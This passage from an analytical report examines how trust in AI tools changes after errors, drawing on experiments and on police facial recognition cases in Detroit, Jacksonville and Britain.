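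After an AI system makes errors, its developers' announcements can affect trust as much as its later performance. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, asked 300 people to classify shapes or animals with a simulated AI. Some were familiar, such as a triangle or a dog, and others were obscure or invented, so people could catch the AI's mistakes only on the familiar ones. The AI was accurate at first, then inaccurate, then accurate again. The return to accuracy alone restored only part of the lost trust. When the AI announced that its model had been updated, trust rose above its original level. An apology helped less, and denying responsibility helped least.

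Accuracy in the last phase was the same for every group, so the announcement itself raised trust. A police supplier that announces an update after a false match could raise officers' trust in the same way, whether or not the update fixed the cause.

When the AI began to misidentify familiar shapes and animals, participants also relied on it less for unfamiliar ones, where they could not check its answers. This is reasonable if a system that makes mistakes on easy cases is also more likely to make them on hard ones. But Carragher and Hancock's face-matching experiments included an aid that was wrong only on pairs that people found easy. Someone who stopped trusting that aid on difficult pairs because of its obvious mistakes would have lost its help where it was most useful.

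### Errors that nobody points out

An error can lower trust only if someone notices it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when nobody reveals the right answer. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor, usually a chatbot. In the first four discussions, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth discussion measured how much this record affected the chatbot's influence.

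When people learned the right answer after each discussion, they came to trust a consistently helpful chatbot 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the helpful chatbot persuaded them 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%, though the researchers treat the two as equally persuasive.

After five discussions with feedback, people could recognise an extreme difference in accuracy between chatbots, but smaller differences were harder to detect. In the first experiment, with 123 students, the helpful chatbot shifted people's confidence further than the one that was right half the time (p = 0.03), but did not persuade them significantly more often (p = 0.09). Police are more likely to choose between systems that are right 90% and 95% of the time, and an officer could not learn that difference from a few cases.

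These results apply better to language models than to lists of candidate faces. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, a conversation was much more persuasive than a bare statement of the answer, and a list of faces includes no argument for the top candidate.

Investigators get much less feedback in casework than participants got in the experiments. Officers who stop someone after a live alert usually find out within minutes whether the alert was right, but an investigator who runs a retrospective search may find out months later, from a defence lawyer, or never. She therefore learns of only some of the system's errors and some of her own.

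None of these experiments was designed to study police officers or forensic examiners. Mehrotra and colleagues came closest by testing retired Dutch officers, but they withheld the scores until the end, so the experiment could not show how officers react to a visible mistake. It is still unknown whether an examiner who catches a false match becomes suitably careful, stops using the software or carries on as before.

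### Hearing of a failure elsewhere

Most officers will never see a serious AI error in their own cases, but many will read about one. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) ran 13 studies with 3,724 people to see how far news of one failure affects expectations of other systems. Participants read about a government algorithm or a government employee making a serious mistake, such as wrongly cutting a disabled woman's hours of care. They then rated, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely), the chance that another algorithm or employee, usually in a different state, would make a similar mistake.

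| Participants | After an algorithm's failure | After a person's failure |
|---|---|---|
| 205 online workers | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| 300 people representative of the US population | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| 202 people who worked or trained in technology | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| 502 online workers, told the usual error rate | 5.44 | 4.77 |

All four differences were significant, and the first three were small to moderate, at about a third of a standard deviation. Participants saw algorithms as more like one another than humans are, and this statistically accounted for the difference. The effect disappeared when participants read that the failing system belonged to a group whose members had little in common.

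Whether it is a mistake to generalise like this depends on how similar the systems are. In Florida, 221 agencies have access to the same face search database, so a technical fault found by one agency should concern the rest. But a chatbot inventing a football match is almost no evidence about the accuracy of fingerprint software. An officer who hears only that "AI got it wrong" cannot tell which kind of failure it was.

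Longoni and colleagues asked people what they expected, not whether they would use a system, and their participants were not police. The closest evidence from officials is Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's finding that Dutch civil servants were reluctant to follow an algorithm soon after the childcare benefits scandal. This reluctance was clear only among those who had known that public bodies used algorithms, which fits the idea that news of a failure reduces reliance. But the experiment did not measure reliance before the scandal, and the civil servants who knew about government algorithms may have differed from the others in other ways.

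### Detroit after three misidentifications

Detroit's is the best-documented example of a police force using facial recognition much less after known errors. Face searches led its officers to misidentify Robert Williams and Michael Oliver in 2019 and Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, in February 2023. All three sued. According to the local news outlet BridgeDetroit, the department ran nine searches in 2025, 91% fewer than in 2023. The yearly figures below come from BridgeDetroit and Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*.

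| Year | Searches | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 115 | First full year under the department's 2019 policy |
| 2021 | 136 | Williams sues |
| 2023 | 100 | Police arrest Woodruff |
| 2024 | 28 | Williams's case settles; stricter rules from August |
| 2025 | 9 | First full year under the stricter rules |

Under the 2019 policy, a match was already only a lead and could never be the sole basis for an arrest. The 2024 settlement also requires officers to have independent and reliable evidence against a person suggested by a face search before they put that person in a photo lineup. In Williams's case, officers had shown six photographs to a shop employee who had seen the theft only on surveillance video. The employee picked Williams, whose photograph was included because the software had suggested him.

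This rule makes a search less useful, even to an officer whose trust in the software has not changed. Before, a match could lead straight to a lineup, and an identification there could support a warrant. Now she needs other evidence before the lineup, and if she has it, she may not need the search. The department attributes the fall to the rules and still defends the software as a source of leads.

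The dates suggest that the written rules don't fully explain the fall in searches. At the 2023 rate, there would have been about 58 searches by the end of July 2024 (100 × 7 ÷ 12). There were only 28 in the whole year, so the fall must have started well before August. Detectives may have lost confidence after Woodruff's arrest, supervisors may have become stricter before the settlement, or the department's lawyers may have advised caution while the case was open. The yearly totals don't show which of these happened.

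Use did not fall after the first known errors either. Searches rose from 115 in 2020 to 136 in 2021, after the police had misidentified Williams and Oliver. If officers lost trust when they heard about those cases, the effect was too small to show in the totals.

Searches also produced possible matches less often, for 60% of requests in 2020 and one of nine in 2025. If the chance of a match had still been 60%, a result that low would have occurred less than once in 200 times. Analysts may have become more cautious about calling a face a possible match, which would be a change in reliance. But officers may also have kept the software for hard cases with poor images, as a "last resort" in the words of Victoria Camille, who sits on the civilian board that oversees the department. The technology may have changed too, because the department has paid no supplier since 2022 and can ask the Michigan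 State Police to run searches.

The public figures cannot show why facial recognition use fell because they leave out the officers' own choices. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) counts only requests that analysts fulfilled. It lists seven up to 14 September, with one possible match and no breaches of policy. The count omits detectives who decided not to ask and those whose requests analysts turned down. If many detectives asked and analysts refused, the rules would explain the fall, but if few asked, the cause could be lost trust or simply knowledge of the rules.

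It is also unclear whether Detroit's investigators are now better at judging when to rely on the system. The department has no figures on how many searches led to an arrest or conviction, so nobody can say how many useful leads it gave up to avoid another wrongful arrest.

### Jacksonville and errors that did not prevent another

At least two wrongful arrests have occurred in the Jacksonville area of Florida. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports that police arrested a man named Dillon in 2023 for allegedly trying to lure a child from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. He told them he had been more than 300 miles away. The main evidence against his alibi was a face match, and the authorities later cleared him. In June 2026, he became a plaintiff in a lawsuit against the Jacksonville Beach Police Department and others.

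In May 2025, deputies from the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office arrested a supermarket assistant manager at work. WLRN's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* reports that, six days earlier, someone had sent photographs of him during a conversation with an undercover officer posing as a 13-year-old girl. Investigators used face recognition to identify him from the photographs. He spent a night in jail, and a court ordered him to live apart from his children. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

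The Dillon arrest therefore came at most about two years before the second, and the first error did not prevent the later one. It is unclear whether the deputies knew about the first error by then. CBS News does not say when the authorities cleared Dillon, and the lawsuit came a year after the second arrest. WLRN also reports that the sheriff's office had arrested the wrong person before because of a face match. It quotes the sheriff, T.K. Waters, criticising reliance on such matches after an earlier case involving his agency. If an officer brought him a match as grounds for an arrest, he said, "that's not how it works". WLRN does not date the remark, so he may have made it after May 2025.

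The second case also differs from the usual false match because the software seems to have been right. The deputies arrested the man in the photographs, but they wrongly assumed that he had also sent the photographs, which the sender had taken from the internet. An officer who had lost all trust in the accuracy of face recognition, and so checked the likeness carefully, would have confirmed the match and could still have made the arrest.

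Other checks would have exposed the mistake. The photographs did not match the sender's own profile picture, and WLRN found no sign that investigators asked for the account's records before the arrest. Under the terms of the state's face search system, a result was already only a lead. Detroit had a similar rule when its officers arrested Woodruff, so such rules evidently need someone to enforce them.

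### British incidents and pauses

In Britain, the incidents of 2025 and 2026 involved several kinds of software. *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026), an article in Police Professional by the computing lecturer Simon Thorne, describes two that involved generative AI. In one, West Midlands Police used information from Microsoft's Copilot while preparing material on a proposed ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters attending a match at Aston Villa in November 2025. Copilot referred to disorder at an earlier match that had never taken place. This is a simple case of over-reliance, since looking up the match would have shown that it did not exist.

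The other incident may have little to do with misplaced trust. Derbyshire's police suspended a detective accused of telling a chatbot to produce case paperwork in ways intended to influence charging decisions. Several rape convictions are under review. The allegations are unproven, and as of 25 August 2026 a criminal investigation was continuing and prosecutors had brought no charges. If the allegations are true, the detective was using the chatbot to get a particular result, and a better sense of its accuracy would not have prevented this.

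In August 2026, police forces in England and Wales were told to pause some uses of generative AI in criminal justice work, including preparing court statements. Alex Murray, who heads the Police.AI centre, said that forces needed to slow down and have systems properly assessed first. The decision came from national level, not from officers who had stopped trusting the tools, and the need for an instruction suggests that officers were still using them for court statements.

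The pause reflected an objection to commercial tools whose output nobody could trace to a source, not a general loss of trust in AI among police leaders. Police.AI is developing its own tools to prepare and check case files, with pilots beginning in 2026 and a national rollout planned for 2027. Thorne argues that a person has to check every important claim against the original evidence, and that reading a draft and finding it reasonable is not enough. He accepts that this checking takes up some of the time the software saves. Officers under pressure therefore have a motive to skip it, even if they know what happened in the West Midlands.

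Essex Police paused live facial recognition for a different reason, which was possible bias. The Daily Perspective's *Algorithm Bias Halts Essex Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026) is the main account, but its details need some caution because the now-inactive news site used AI to write its articles. The article reports that the force commissioned two academic studies. In one, a test with 188 volunteers during a real deployment, the system was 27% more likely to identify Black people correctly than people of other ethnicities. The other found no statistically significant bias. The force itself decided to pause while it worked with the supplier on an update. By March 2026, after further academic advice and changes to its procedures, it said it was ready to start again.

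Officers on the street could hardly have noticed this problem. The system recognised people on the watchlist at different rates depending on their ethnic group, and it gives no alert when it fails to recognise someone. For instance, if it recognised 70 of every 100 people on the watchlist from other groups, it would recognise about 89 of every 100 Black people on it. Officers would see mostly correct alerts for both groups, and Essex had earlier reported only one wrong alert out of 61. If a force had waited for its officers to lose trust in the system, it would probably never have paused its use.

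No account of these pauses, or of Detroit's rule change, includes a survey of officers' willingness to use the systems before and after. The nearest hint is that operational police complained in 2024 when leaders raised the national database's match threshold. Those officers still wanted the matches, though they may not have known about the tests that prompted the change.
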